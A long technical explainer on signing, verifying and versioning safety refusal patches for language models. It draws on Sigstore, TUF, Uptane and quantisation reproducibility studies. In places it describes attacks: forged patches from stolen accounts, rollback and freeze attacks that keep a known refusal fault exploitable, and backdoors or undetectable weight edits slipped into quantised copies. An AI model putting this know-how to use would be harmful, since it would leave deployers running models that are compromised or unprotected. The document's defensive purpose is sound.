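The log doesn't stop anyone from signing, so a thief using the vendor's account can add an entry just as the vendor can. The log also doesn't help with OMS signatures made with a bare key or an ordinary certificate, because those bundles contain the key or the certificate chain but no log record. Someone who steals a bare key can forge a patch for a single customer without leaving any public trace.

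Forgeries in the log go unnoticed unless someone checks it. Sigstore advises signers to watch for entries under their own identity, and when it released version 1.1.1 of the library in October 2025, it was still developing a tool to do this automatically. The vendor should compare every entry under its identity with its own list of released patches. Looking only for signatures at odd hours could miss a forgery signed on the day of a real release. The hospital can't make this comparison for the vendor because it doesn't know which patches the vendor meant to sign.

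A vendor can also run private versions of Sigstore's services. This keeps its signing events out of public view, but then only people with access to the private log can notice a forgery.

### Three attacks on version 1

The table below shows the results of the checks when something goes wrong with the refusal patch. The second row is the same as the first, except that the changed bit is in the signed list instead of the vectors.

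| What happened | Signature | Signer | File digests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit of `prefix.safetensors` changed | valid | expected | one differs | rejected |
| One bit of the signed list changed | invalid | not reached | not reached | rejected |
| A stranger replaced the patch and signed it | valid | not the vendor | not reached | rejected |
| A thief signed a patch with the vendor's account | valid | expected | all match | accepted |

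In the first case, the digest of the vectors might change from `7c1e…` to `e04b…`. The hospital can't tell from this whether an attacker changed the file or the download went wrong, or how large the change was. It should discard the patch, download it again, and contact the vendor if the second copy also fails.

The error message may not identify why verification failed. Red Hat demonstrated the tool by signing a small Granite model and deleting its configuration file. Verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch", although the signature on the list was still intact. A hospital technician who saw that message might suspect forgery when a file was missing.

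The stranger's bundle would contain a genuine certificate, a correct signature and a real log entry, all in the stranger's name. Knowing that a patch is "signed" is therefore of little use unless the hospital also checks the signer's name. The stranger might register an account whose name differs from the vendor's by one letter, which a person could miss, so the software should compare the signer's identity with the vendor's stored identity.

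If a thief signs a patch with the vendor's account, the hospital sees "Verification succeeded", as it would for a real patch. Suppose the thief signs at 2 a.m., the hospital's system installs the patch at 3 a.m., and the vendor's staff see the log entry at 8 a.m. The hospital has then run a forged patch for five hours, even though the log worked as intended. The hospital could wait a day after the log entry before installing any patch, which would give the vendor time to notice a forgery. But the fault that the patch fixes would remain for another day, so waiting makes sense only if the vendor checks the log promptly.

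CoSAI says the risk of a dishonest model hub altering a model is "completely eliminated" by signing. This is true if the hospital performs all four checks and knows which signer to expect. But the hub could still withhold version 2 or keep offering version 1 with its valid signature.

### The cost of hashing

Checking a signature takes about the same time for any patch or model, because the signature covers a short statement. Hashing takes longer for larger files.

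*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, can take up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At 32 bits per parameter, the model is about 6.4 GB, which implies a speed of roughly 0.25 GB per second. At that speed, hashing would take about 0.02 seconds for the 4.71 MB Llama-2-7B patch file, about 53 seconds for the 13 GB model, and nearly seven minutes for a 100 GB model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) similarly states that hashing a 100 GB model with SHA-256 on an ordinary processor can take several minutes.

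Patches can therefore make verification much faster for a deployer that runs many variants of one model. At the speed above, hashing 30 separately fine-tuned copies of a 13 GB model would take about 26 minutes, while hashing one copy and 30 patches would take under a minute.

The hospital also needs to check the base model M, because the patch was trained for a particular copy of it. This check takes the most computation. The hospital could hash M once at installation, but this would miss later tampering. Gan and Ghodsi recommend checking a model before each use, and mention a case in which an intern at ByteDance sabotaged the company's internal models.

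Faster hashing makes frequent checks more practical. An ordinary hash function processes a file in sequence, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Sentry, a system by Gan and Ghodsi, divides the model into blocks, hashes many of them at the same time on a graphics processor (GPU), and combines the results. One of its methods is a Merkle tree, as in a transparency log. For models, Sentry was up to 269 times faster than their baseline on an ordinary processor. Even a tenth of that best-case speedup would cut 53 seconds to about two. Sentry also checks the model after it is loaded into the GPU's memory, which removes most opportunities to alter the model between the check and its use.

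OMS can also hash portions of large files separately, and a deployer can check only the files it uses. A vendor of small patches needs neither feature. Hashing a patch takes too little time to justify skipping the check.

### Adoption

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. Since March 2025 it has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in NGC, its catalogue of models and other software. Users see a "Signed" badge and can verify a download themselves with the open-source tool and NVIDIA's certificate.

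The published procedure uses a certificate chain, so users don't look for an entry in Sigstore's public log. They download the certificate from NGC's own servers, so an intruder who controlled those servers could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. A careful deployer would therefore get the certificate once, confirm it by another route and store it. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Verifying it with NVIDIA's certificate shows that NVIDIA published those files but does not independently show that Meta made them.

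The evidence for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, is weaker. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but it also describes the work as an experiment and a prototype, and does not report a general release. In the prototype, the hub automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This takes model makers almost no effort, but the signature shows only which account uploaded the files. An intruder who took over a vendor's hub account would get a valid signature, and so would a vendor who accidentally uploaded the wrong file. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing during training, which would let the hub and its users check that an upload matches what the vendor trained.

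IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore, using its own login provider and a named IBM identity that users enter when they verify. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns of changes that could break existing set-ups. Red Hat distributes its own version of the signing tool. PyPI (2026), the main public index of Python software, lists the April 2026 release as a "Tech Preview". Sigstore's library was also labelled "alpha" in October 2025, even though it had passed version 1.0.

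All these publishers sign whole models. A vendor that uses the same tools for patches should tell customers which version of the verification tool to use, and should test each new version before customers switch to it. Otherwise a change in the tool could make a hospital reject a good patch.

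## Tying a patch to the exact model it was made for

The bundle for version 1 of the refusal patch lists three files, and none of them identifies the copy of M that the vendor used in training. If the hospital runs a different build of M, or has changed M since installing it, every check in the previous section still passes. The software then puts the vectors in front of the hospital's inputs, and they may affect the hospital's model in ways the vendor never tested.

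Software can load a prefix into the wrong model without showing an error message. A prefix fits any model whose embeddings have the right length, and Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B all use 4,096 numbers per embedding. Software that checks only the shape of the file would load a prefix made for one of them into either of the others.

### Moving a prefix to a different model

A written safety instruction means roughly the same thing to every model that has learned English, but a learned vector does not, because training chose its numbers to reduce a loss calculated with one model's weights. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) points out that even when two models have embeddings of the same length, there is no reason for a position in one model's embedding space to mean the same in the other's. Each model arranges that space during its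 own training. Replacing each vector with the nearest real token doesn't help.

*Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) tested whether learned prompts could be moved directly between BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models whose embeddings both have 768 numbers. The moved prompts had an accuracy of around 0.1%.

Learned prompts can be translated between models. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, successfully projected them into the space of other models, and *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* trains a small network for this, using words in both models' vocabularies as reference points. But the translated prefix contains different numbers, so it is a new patch that the vendor would have to test and sign like any other.

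### Moving an adapter to an updated model

A hospital is more likely to have an updated or fine-tuned copy of M than an unrelated model. Nobody appears to have published a test of a safety prefix on such a copy, and the closest evidence comes from LoRA adapters.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied adapters that learn a phone user's habits, such as how the user tags films. The researchers moved adapters for 19 users from Qwen3-4B to a later release with the same layers and vocabulary but further training. The adapters loaded normally, but accuracy fell for 18 of the 19 users, and by 7.2 percentage points on average. The updated model mistagged 23% of the films that the old one had tagged correctly, but the average fell by much less because it also correctly tagged some films that the old one had got wrong. A vendor that compared only average refusal rates before and after an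 update could likewise miss particular requests that the model had stopped refusing.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, further trained Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical papers, then product reviews, then computer science papers, then news. After each stage, they tested an adapter made for the original model. It always did worse than it had on the original model, but better than no adapter. Of the four stages, it did best after the last, when the model had received the most extra training. The researchers suggest this is because news resembles the model's original training data. A deployer therefore can't tell whether a patch will still work from the amount of extra training alone.

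These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, so their percentages don't apply to refusals. A method called PortLLM deliberately reuses an old adapter, termed a "patch", by applying it directly to the updated model. That may be good enough for a film-tagging service, where a partial benefit is better than none. But the vendor of a safety patch needs to know which part of the benefit remains, and that requires new tests.

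Larger updates can stop an adapter from loading. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, while its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24 layers, most of them of a new type, and a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. An adapter for the old model cannot attach to many of the new layers. A prefix lacks this accidental protection because it changes only the input. Between Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini, the vocabulary grew sixfold but the width of the model stayed the same, so a prefix for the first would still fit the second.

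Chen and colleagues report that Apple's documentation ties each adapter to a particular version of its on-device model, which changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of model updates, assumes that developers retrain the adapter for every task when the base model changes. *LoRA-X* (2025) proposes an image-model adapter that can move between versions without retraining. The adapter can only strengthen or weaken features the base model already has, and the method relies on the two versions having closely related layers. A vendor of safety patches could try something similar, but would still need to test the result on each version.

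### One reference model, several patches

In the safety prefix paper, Arif and colleagues also used reference models from a different family than the model they were patching. The patched Llama-2-7B had a toxic rate of 18.3% with its own safer version as the reference, 8.3% with Aya-23, and 5.0% with Llama-3. For Llama-3-8B, the three rates were between 18.3% and 23.3%. These results compare reference models used to make a patch, so they aren't evidence that a single patch works on several models.

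In each case the reference model only wrote example answers, and the researchers trained a separate prefix for each target model on those answers. They never moved the prefix vectors from one model to another. One safe model can supply training data for a range of targets, even across families, because every model can take text as input.

The paper is easy to misread this way. It describes the patches as "portable" and "architecture-agnostic", and its results table swaps the symbols for the patched model and the reference model in the column headings. But the paper also gives the training cost per target model, which makes sense only if each target needs its own patch. A vendor that supports four builds of M must therefore train, test and sign four patches.

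### Quantised copies

Many deployers run a quantised copy of a model, which saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, such as four instead of 16. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, so the copy has a different digest and may behave a little differently.

Arif and colleagues trained and tested their refusal patches on 4-bit models, so their result of zero unsafe answers in 320 requests applies to 4-bit copies. A patch might work equally well on the 16-bit originals, but the paper doesn't report trying it. The vendor should state the precision it used and test any other precision it wants to support.

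Naming the exact quantised copy is harder than it sounds. Where a model maker does sign its model, the signature typically covers the full-precision weights, and someone else usually makes and publishes the small copies. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could confirm that such a copy really came from the signed original. They write the quantised file as

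- Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where T is the conversion and W the full-precision weights. The recipe θ says how many bits each part of the model gets. C is calibration data, which tells the software which weights matter most, and M here stands for the tokenizer, chat template and other non-weight parts (not the vendor's model). E is the computing environment, including the version of the conversion program and how someone compiled it. If an outsider has all of these, they can repeat the conversion and compare digests.

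In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a large model hub. GGUF is a popular file format for quantised models. Two repositories contained no model weights, and none of the other 198, which came from 61 publishers, recorded enough to rebuild its file bit for bit. GGUF has no field for the computing environment. Of the repositories' descriptions, 19 named the version of the conversion program, but none fully described how that program was compiled.

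The source material was much easier to get. For 148 of the 198 repositories, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were publicly available. This count is generous because it includes repositories where the weights were available only from the declared base model, and those would be the wrong weights for a fine-tuned copy. The number falls to 111 if the repository itself must supply the weights.

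The zero reflects poor record-keeping, and many of the files turned out to be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files, a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of each of four Qwen models. Using only the publisher's descriptions, they could rebuild one. After they supplied two settings that the descriptions left out, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an x86 processor, the kind in most servers, and five matched on an arm64 processor.

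The first missing setting was the recipe. A description might list only "Q4_K_M", the name of a standard 4-bit recipe, even though the publisher had given some parts of the model more bits than that recipe does. A rebuilder can recover these choices from the header of the finished file.

The second was a compiler setting called floating-point contraction. To calculate a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or do both steps together and round once. The answers sometimes differ in the last digit. Quantisation software looks for the best scale for each small block of weights, and a last-digit difference can lead it to choose another scale, which changes the stored numbers, so two honest people can start from the same weights and end up with different files.

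The researchers tested quality on only one model, where perplexity was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a difference within the measurement error. For the recent software releases, turning contraction off made the 4-bit files identical on both processors, but the conversion program leaves it on by default.

The eighth file came from an older release whose output also depends on the processor's instruction set, and the researchers could not reproduce it with any of six configurations. When they recalculated the calibration data from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published values, and using the new version changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers therefore have to release the calibration file itself, with its digest.

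Liu and Tsai argue that signing the quantised file instead would not be enough, because the signature would prove who published the file but not that it is a faithful conversion of the signed original. A dishonest publisher could insert a backdoor during conversion and still produce a valid signature. The publisher is usually not the company that signed the original, so no signature connects the two files. To check the connection, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same digest, which works only if honest conversions always produce the same digest.

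Accepting files that only nearly match the original model would leave room for tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small, evenly scattered changes could pass as ordinary variation between computers. In two of three trials, a targeted change to the stored numbers for a single token changed the model's next word while staying below every detection threshold. These results are a good reason to compare digests exactly, even though doing so will sometimes reject a harmless file.

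Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a list of the inputs and settings, so that others can repeat the conversion and publish the result in a public log. This would not catch a model whose maker designed it to behave well at full precision and badly after quantisation, because an honest conversion would reproduce the fault. Other researchers have demonstrated such attacks, although Liu and Tsai couldn't get one to work in their own small trial. This risk is another reason not to assume that a patch tested at one precision will behave the same at another.

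The study covers one conversion program running on ordinary processors. The four Qwen repositories in the main trial all came from one publisher, which discloses more than most. Both files of a Granite model from that publisher also matched once the recipe was known. The match rate for all 198 repositories could be quite different.

The easiest solution for a safety patch is for the vendor to publish its own quantised copy of M, train the patch on that copy and name the copy's digest. The vendor can also use a copy made by someone else and name that copy's digest. The hospital then knows which file the vendor used, but not whether the file is a faithful copy of M. If the hospital quantises M itself, its file may not match anyone's digest, even though the hospital did nothing wrong.

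### The tokenizer, the template and other settings

A prefix's effect depends on the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights. The tokenizer determines how text becomes rows of numbers, so changing it can change the rows the model receives for the same question. The chat template is the markers and fixed text that the software puts around each message. If a refusal patch was trained on questions in one template, another template may arrange the text in a way the patch wasn't trained on.

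The prefix's position also matters. It normally comes first, so no other input affects how the model processes it. If the hospital's software puts another learned prompt before it, the model combines the safety vectors with information that was absent in training. A LoRA adapter can have a similar effect from inside the model. If the software keeps the adapter in a separate file, the base model's files and digest stay the same even though the running model behaves differently. Patches can also interfere with one another, so the vendor has to say which other add-ons it accounted for.

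Spoczynski and Melara argue that a signing system for LoRA and prefix tuning should verify both the base model and the added parameters, and keep a cryptographic link between them. They also point out that every round of fine-tuning or quantisation requires new digests and a new signature.

Signing only a model's weights is unsafe because an attacker can change a system's output without touching them. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) show this in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. They studied fifteen systems in which someone re-releases a model with altered templates, scripts and configuration files, which shape what goes into the model and what users see. The test changes were harmless, such as adding a visible banner. A signature that covered only the weights, program packages or containers remained valid because the signed files hadn't changed.

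The remedy is to sign the whole bundle, including every template and configuration file. The researchers argue that this blocks the attack by construction, which is right as long as the deployer checks every file and accepts only the original publisher's signature.

OMS signs every file in the patch folder together. But the template and tokenizer that M uses are in M's folder, and serving software often lets an operator substitute another template. The signed patch therefore also has to identify M's template and tokenizer.

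### Extending the manifest

The vendor can do this without changing the signing format. It adds a fourth file, `target.json`, to the patch folder and signs the folder again. The new file's digest joins the signed list, so nobody can alter the requirements without breaking the signature. For version 1 of the refusal patch, the file might contain the following, again with invented digests:

| What the patch depends on | Entry in `target.json` |
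|---|---|
| Base model weights | vendor's 4-bit build of M, `91d3…` |
| Tokenizer | `e6b0…` |
| Chat template | `2f7a…` |
| Numerical precision | 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic |
| Other adapters and prefixes | none |
| Position | 50 vectors, before all other input |

The digest of the weights covers how the file stores them, but not the precision the server uses for its calculations. Precision and position are settings, so the hospital's software has to compare them with its own configuration.

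OMS verification confirms only that `target.json` is genuine. The hospital needs a second program, or an addition to its serving software, that reads the file and compares each entry with the model it is about to patch. The patch is refused if any entry differs. The results for several set-ups would be:

| What the hospital runs | Signature, signer and patch files | Comparison with `target.json` | Result |
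|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's 4-bit build | all pass | all entries match | accepted |
| Vendor's 16-bit build | all pass | weights are `4d85…` | refused |
| 4-bit copy the hospital made itself | all pass | weights are `b61c…` | refused |
| Vendor's 4-bit build with an edited template | all pass | template is `70ae…` | refused |
| Vendor's 4-bit build with a medical adapter | all pass | one adapter found, none allowed | refused |

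In the second case, the hospital has a genuine patch for the wrong build. Without `target.json`, its software would have accepted the patch and the staff would have believed the 16-bit model was protected. The software should report which entry differed, so a technician can request the right patch and doesn't suspect a forgery.

Some of these refusals will be unnecessary. The hospital's own 4-bit copy might behave almost exactly like the vendor's, and the edited template might differ only in the hospital's name. The vendor can prevent refusals over such template details by supplying them as ordinary text instead. For the rest, refusing is the better default because a digest mismatch doesn't show whether the difference is harmless or disables the patch. The hospital could override the refusal after running its own tests, but the vendor's test results would no longer apply to the hospital's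 model.

A vendor that wants to support more builds can test the same vectors on each one and list those that pass. A build that fails needs its own prefix. Training a prefix takes little compute, so testing is likely to take more work. Adding a build to `target.json` changes the file's digest, so the vendor has to sign and issue the patch again even though the vectors are the same.

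## Version order, withheld updates and withdrawal

A patch's signature stays valid after the patch has gone out of date. Suppose version 1 of the refusal patch misses dangerous requests written in Spanish, and the vendor issues version 2 to fix this. An attacker who controls a mirror (a server that holds copies of the vendor's files) can still offer version 1 to a hospital that asked for the latest patch, and it will pass every check described so far.

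In a rollback attack, the attacker offers a deployer an older version than one it already knows about. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps answering the deployer's update checks with an old response, so the deployer never learns that a newer version exists. Neither attack requires stealing a key or altering a file.

Withholding a safety patch helps an attacker more than withholding most updates, because releasing the patch makes the fault easier to find. The release notes may describe the fault, and even without them, anyone who can download the base model can run it with both versions and look for requests that only version 1 lets through. Uptane, a standard for vehicle software updates, lists this kind of comparison between releases among attackers' possible goals. The attacker can then exploit the fault for as long as the hospital stays on version 1. The hospital's staff are unlikely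 to notice, since the model behaves as it did the week before.

### Outdated Linux packages

Linux distributions faced this problem long before anyone patched language models. Their users install software with package managers, which often download from mirrors run by outside organisations. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) studied ten package managers and found all of them vulnerable to freeze attacks.

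The researchers easily gained control of a mirror. They invented a company with its own website and administrator, rented a server for $200 a month and applied to five distributions. All five made the server an official mirror, and military and government computers were among those that then contacted it.

Most package managers refused to replace an installed package with an older one, so old packages mainly endangered people installing something for the first time. Safety patches have the same weakness, because a hospital with version 2 on record can refuse version 1, but one setting up its first server has no earlier record to check against. Three of the package managers included a date in their signed package lists but never checked that a new list was later than the last one.

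Some distributions used automated programs to test whether their mirrors were up to date. Cappos and colleagues point out that an attacker could recognise the testing program and send it current files while sending old ones to selected victims. A vendor therefore can't protect its customers just by inspecting its mirrors, and the customer's own software has to detect the attack.

### How The Update Framework detects old files

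The Update Framework is a specification for distributing software updates safely. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes the original design. The design adds a small set of signed lists that establish which files are current, and it divides the signing among four roles with separate keys. The specification doesn't restrict what the files contain, so a vendor could use it for patches. The expiry periods below are one possible choice for the refusal patch.

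| Role | What its list contains | Main attack it stops | Keys | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | the public keys for every role, and how many must sign | continued use of a stolen key | several, offline | two years |
| Targets | the name, size and digest of each patch file | substitution of another file | several, offline | three months |
| Snapshot | the version number of every targets list | mixing lists from different dates | one, offline | two weeks |
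| Timestamp | the version number and digest of the latest snapshot list | hiding a new release | one, online | one day |

Every list also has its own version number, which rises each time the vendor changes the list. When the hospital's software looks for an update, it works through the lists in order:

1. It looks for newer root lists, one at a time. It accepts list 5 only if enough of the keys named in list 4, and enough of those named in list 5, have signed it.
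2. It downloads the timestamp list and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date.
3. It downloads the snapshot list and compares it with the digest in the timestamp list. It then makes the same checks as before, and also confirms that no targets list has gone back to a lower version number.
4. It downloads the targets list, whose version number must match the one in the snapshot list.
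5. It downloads the patch, stopping at the listed size so that a hostile server can't fill the disk, and compares the digests.

The version numbers stop rollback. If the hospital has already seen timestamp list 41, its software rejects list 40 and reports a possible attack.

The expiry dates stop an attacker from hiding a release for long. Suppose the vendor signs a timestamp list at 9 a.m. on Monday and releases version 2 an hour later. An attacker who keeps sending the 9 a.m. list can hide version 2 for 23 hours. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday the list expires, and the hospital's software reports that it can't get current information. The attacker can still block the download, but the hospital knows to call the vendor. Expiry also protects a newly installed server, which has no earlier version number to compare against.

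The snapshot list matters most when several teams sign separate targets lists. Suppose one team signs the patches and another signs the program that loads them, and version 2 of the patch needs the newest loader. Without the snapshot list, an attacker could offer version 2 with last year's loader, and both would have valid signatures.

Thresholds limit the damage from a single stolen key. A threshold is the number of different keys that must sign a list before anyone accepts it. Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds for the root and targets roles, and think requiring two keys out of two is enough to give a small project some protection. The keys must be kept on separate systems, since an intruder who takes over a laptop holding both can meet the threshold.

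Samuel and colleagues also worked out what an attacker who can answer the deployer's requests could do with each role's keys. With only the timestamp key, the attacker could keep signing fresh timestamp lists that point to an old snapshot list until one of the other lists expired, which in the example takes at most two weeks. Enough targets keys to meet the threshold would be useless alone, because the timestamp and snapshot lists would still point to the genuine targets list. To install a malicious patch, the attacker would need the keys for the timestamp, snapshot and targets roles, or enough root keys to replace them. The timestamp key can therefore stay on a networked computer that signs automatically every day, because stealing it alone isn't enough to install a malicious patch.

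### Version order in model signing

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) appears to have no equivalent rules. Published descriptions of its signed statement mention no release counter, expiry date for the signed files or way to mark a release as current. The name `refusal-patch-v1` contains a number, but none of OMS's four verification checks compares it with an earlier release. A keyless signer's signature does not expire with the certificate used to make it. An entry in a transparency log shows that the vendor signed version 1, but not that version 1 is still the latest.

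The vendor can use both systems by signing the patch folder with OMS and then listing its files in a targets list. Cappos and colleagues recommended a similar combination for Linux packages, because people sometimes receive a single package by hand and need to check it. They added the extra layer to their own package manager, Stork, with an overhead of 2% to 5%. If the vendor's support desk emails a patch to the hospital, the OMS signature shows who made it, but the hospital still has to check the current lists for a newer version.

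Signing a new timestamp list every day is a burden for a vendor that releases two patches a year. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular signing by far the most controversial part of the framework and describes the threat it addresses as narrow. If the vendor's signing service fails for a day, every customer gets a false alarm. Daily signing is still reasonable for safety patches, because someone who knows the fault in version 1 has a direct reason to hide version 2. A small vendor could sign weekly instead and accept that an attacker could hide a release for up to a week.

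Under the framework, the deployer's software determines what happens when a list expires. The hospital should keep running the patch it has and alert a technician. If its software removed the patch instead, an attacker could disable the patch just by cutting the connection to the vendor.

### Deployers that need different patches

Customers that run different builds of M may need different patches. Vehicle makers have a harder version of this problem, because a single vehicle contains many small computers that need different software. Uptane adapts the framework by using two repositories:

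- The Image repository holds all the files and their signed descriptions. People control it, and it changes fairly rarely.
- The Director repository is an automated service that signs a list of files for each vehicle.

Each vehicle sends the Director a signed report of what it has installed. The Director compares the report with its records and chooses the updates. In the basic set-up, the vehicle installs a file only if both repositories have signed matching information about it.

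A vendor of safety patches could use the same arrangement, with each deployer reporting the digests of its base model and current patch. An attacker who took over the Director couldn't introduce a forged patch, because the Image repository would not have signed it. The attacker could still choose a genuine patch that was old or meant for another build. To prevent this, Uptane recommends that the signed description of each file include a release counter, which must not go down, and a list of compatible hardware. For a patch, the digests in `target.json` would serve the same purpose as the hardware list.

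The reports would also let the vendor notice that a hospital was still on version 1 a week after the release of version 2. Each report contains a new number, so an attacker can't hide the problem by resending an old report. Some hospitals may not want the vendor to know exactly what they run, and the simpler framework suits them better. Uptane's designers suggest that Uptane could suit medical devices, but nobody appears to have published a version for model patches.

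Rollback checks can also block honest users. *Failed to update Director metadata*, a discussion on the support forum of the hardware maker Toradex, describes genuine devices that stopped accepting updates and reported a rollback attempt. Someone had probably set the devices up again without clearing the old version records from all their parts. A hospital that restores a server from a backup could have similar trouble, so it needs a documented way to reset these records.

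### Withdrawing a bad version

Suppose version 2 catches the Spanish requests but also makes the model refuse ordinary questions about drug doses. Doctors complain, and the vendor decides version 1 was the lesser problem. AI companies have withdrawn whole model updates over bad behaviour, so a patch vendor should expect to need to withdraw patches too.

If the vendor puts version 1 back on its server, the hospital's software will refuse it. Uptane's *Exceptional operations* explains that the standard rejects both a list with a lower version number and a file with a lower release counter. The hospital could switch off these checks for an afternoon, but an attacker could then supply an old version too, and could also send a fake notice asking hospitals to switch the checks off.

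The vendor should instead issue version 3, which contains the vectors from version 1:

| Release | Release counter | Digest of the vectors | Targets list | Response of a hospital running version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 | `7c1e…` | 1 | refuses it as a rollback |
| Version 2 | 2 | `b92f…` | 2 | already has it |
| Version 3 | 3 | `7c1e…` | 3 | accepts it |

The hospital's rollback checks stay on throughout. An attacker can't do the same, because a new targets list must be signed with the vendor's targets keys. The Update Framework numbers versions of the lists, not the files, so under that framework alone the vendor could sign a third list that pointed to the original version 1 folder. A new release number also satisfies Uptane's counter and is less confusing for the hospital's technicians.

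Version 3 also brings back the fault with Spanish requests, which attackers may know about by now. The release notes should warn the hospital so that it can take other precautions until version 4 is ready. If the vendor puts the digest `7c1e…` on a list of banned files when it replaces version 1, the hospital's software will reject version 3, which has the same digest. The vendor can avoid this by banning releases by number.

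Deleting version 2 from the server would stop new customers from downloading it, but the hospital would keep running its copy. If no earlier version were acceptable, version 3 could be a signed instruction to run M without a refusal patch, provided the hospital's software had been written to carry out such an instruction.

### Replacing stolen keys

In August 2008, an intruder got Red Hat's signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote access. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe in special hardware, but Samuel and colleagues note that it had no secure way to make customers stop trusting the malicious packages. Around the same time, an intruder broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, another Linux distribution. Fedora sent out a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, even though the intruder might have had the old key.

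With the framework, the vendor replaces a stolen targets key by signing a new root list that leaves it out. An attacker might keep the hospital from receiving the new list, but expiry dates limit how long this can work. Samuel and colleagues call the new list explicit revocation and the expiry implicit revocation. A vendor needs both because explicit revocation is quick but, unlike expiry, works only if the hospital receives the new list.

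Before the vendor replaces a stolen key, the thief might also sign a list with an enormous version number, so that the hospital's software rejects all the vendor's later lists as too old. This is called a fast-forward attack. To recover, the software deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot lists whenever a new root list changes the keys for those roles.

The root keys are the vendor's emergency keys. The vendor could create five, store them in separate places and require signatures from any three. It could then lose two and still replace its other keys, and a thief with only two could not use them. If a thief got three, the vendor would have to deliver a new root list by a separate route, such as a courier, and deployers should assume that the thief had already installed something on their machines.

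To sign urgent fixes quickly, a vendor can have more signers than the threshold requires. If any two of five people can sign, for example, two will nearly always be available, even on a Sunday. This is safer than keeping an emergency targets key that one employee can use alone, because a thief who found that key would need no other key to sign.

### Deployers without a connection

Some hospitals keep their model servers off the internet, and others may switch a server on after a year in storage. A server with old root keys can catch up by downloading each root list it missed and checking its signatures against the previous list's keys. The vendor therefore has to keep every root list available.

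A timestamp list that is valid for one day will have expired if the drive carrying it takes a week to reach the hospital's offline server. The hospital could run the full check on a connected computer, copy the patch and its lists to a drive, and have the offline server repeat every check except the one for the timestamp's expiry. The server can't detect a new version until the next delivery, so a hospital that imports patches monthly may run a faulty one for a month. The only real way to shorten that delay is to make deliveries more often.

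Expiry dates also depend on a correct clock. If an attacker sets a server's clock back, expired lists become valid again. Uptane requires every computer it updates to have a secure source of time, and an offline hospital server needs one too.

### Staged release

An update system that protects against old files also helps a bad new file spread quickly. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a content update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon software. The update came from CrowdStrike and was a data file, which the company distinguishes from program code. Checking the file's origin or version number would not have stopped it.

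CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing input. The file contained rules for spotting suspicious activity. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. In the tests and early releases, the 21st entry was a wildcard that matched anything, so the program never had to read the missing input. A rule released on 19 July required an actual value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed.

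A checking program had examined the new file, but it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024) says that the company trusted this release partly because one in March and three in April had worked as expected. A patch vendor could make the same mistake by assuming that version 2 will load properly because version 1 did. It should run each new version in the serving software that its customers use.

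CrowdStrike's root-cause report also concluded that each of these updates should have gone out in stages. The company made several changes:

- Its programs now check that the number of inputs matches, both when engineers build the software and when it runs on a customer's computer.
- Automated tests use a real value in every field in place of the wildcard.
- Every new set of rules goes through testing, where previously a test of the first set had stood in for the rest.
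- An update goes first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups. The company waits and collects data after each step, and can reverse the update.
- Customers can choose where and when to install these updates.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) lists the staged release process as complete. This is the company's own account, although it also hired two outside firms to review the code.

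The vendor might send version 2 of the refusal patch to 1% of its customers, wait a day, then send it to 10% and finally to everyone. The hospital could do the same internally by starting with one server. A crash is obvious within minutes, but it may take days of use to notice that a patch makes the model wrongly refuse questions about drug doses, so the vendor has to decide beforehand which complaints or measurements would stop the release.

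A hospital in the last group will see no update for several days, which is also what it would see in a freeze attack. The vendor can prevent this confusion by signing a fresh list for each group, which Uptane's Director could produce. The list would name version 1 as current until the hospital's turn came. Staging also leaves the known fault unpatched for longer at most customers. If attackers are already exploiting the fault, the vendor may have to shorten each wait to an hour, but even an hour with a small group would be long enough to catch a patch that crashes the server.

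## Checking the patch when it is loaded and served

A patch that passes every check on its files can still fail to protect anyone, because the hospital's software has to read it, attach it to M and put it in front of each question. A safe order is:

1. Fetch: the software downloads the patch folder and treats its files as plain bytes.
2. Verify: it checks the signature, the signer, the digests and the version.
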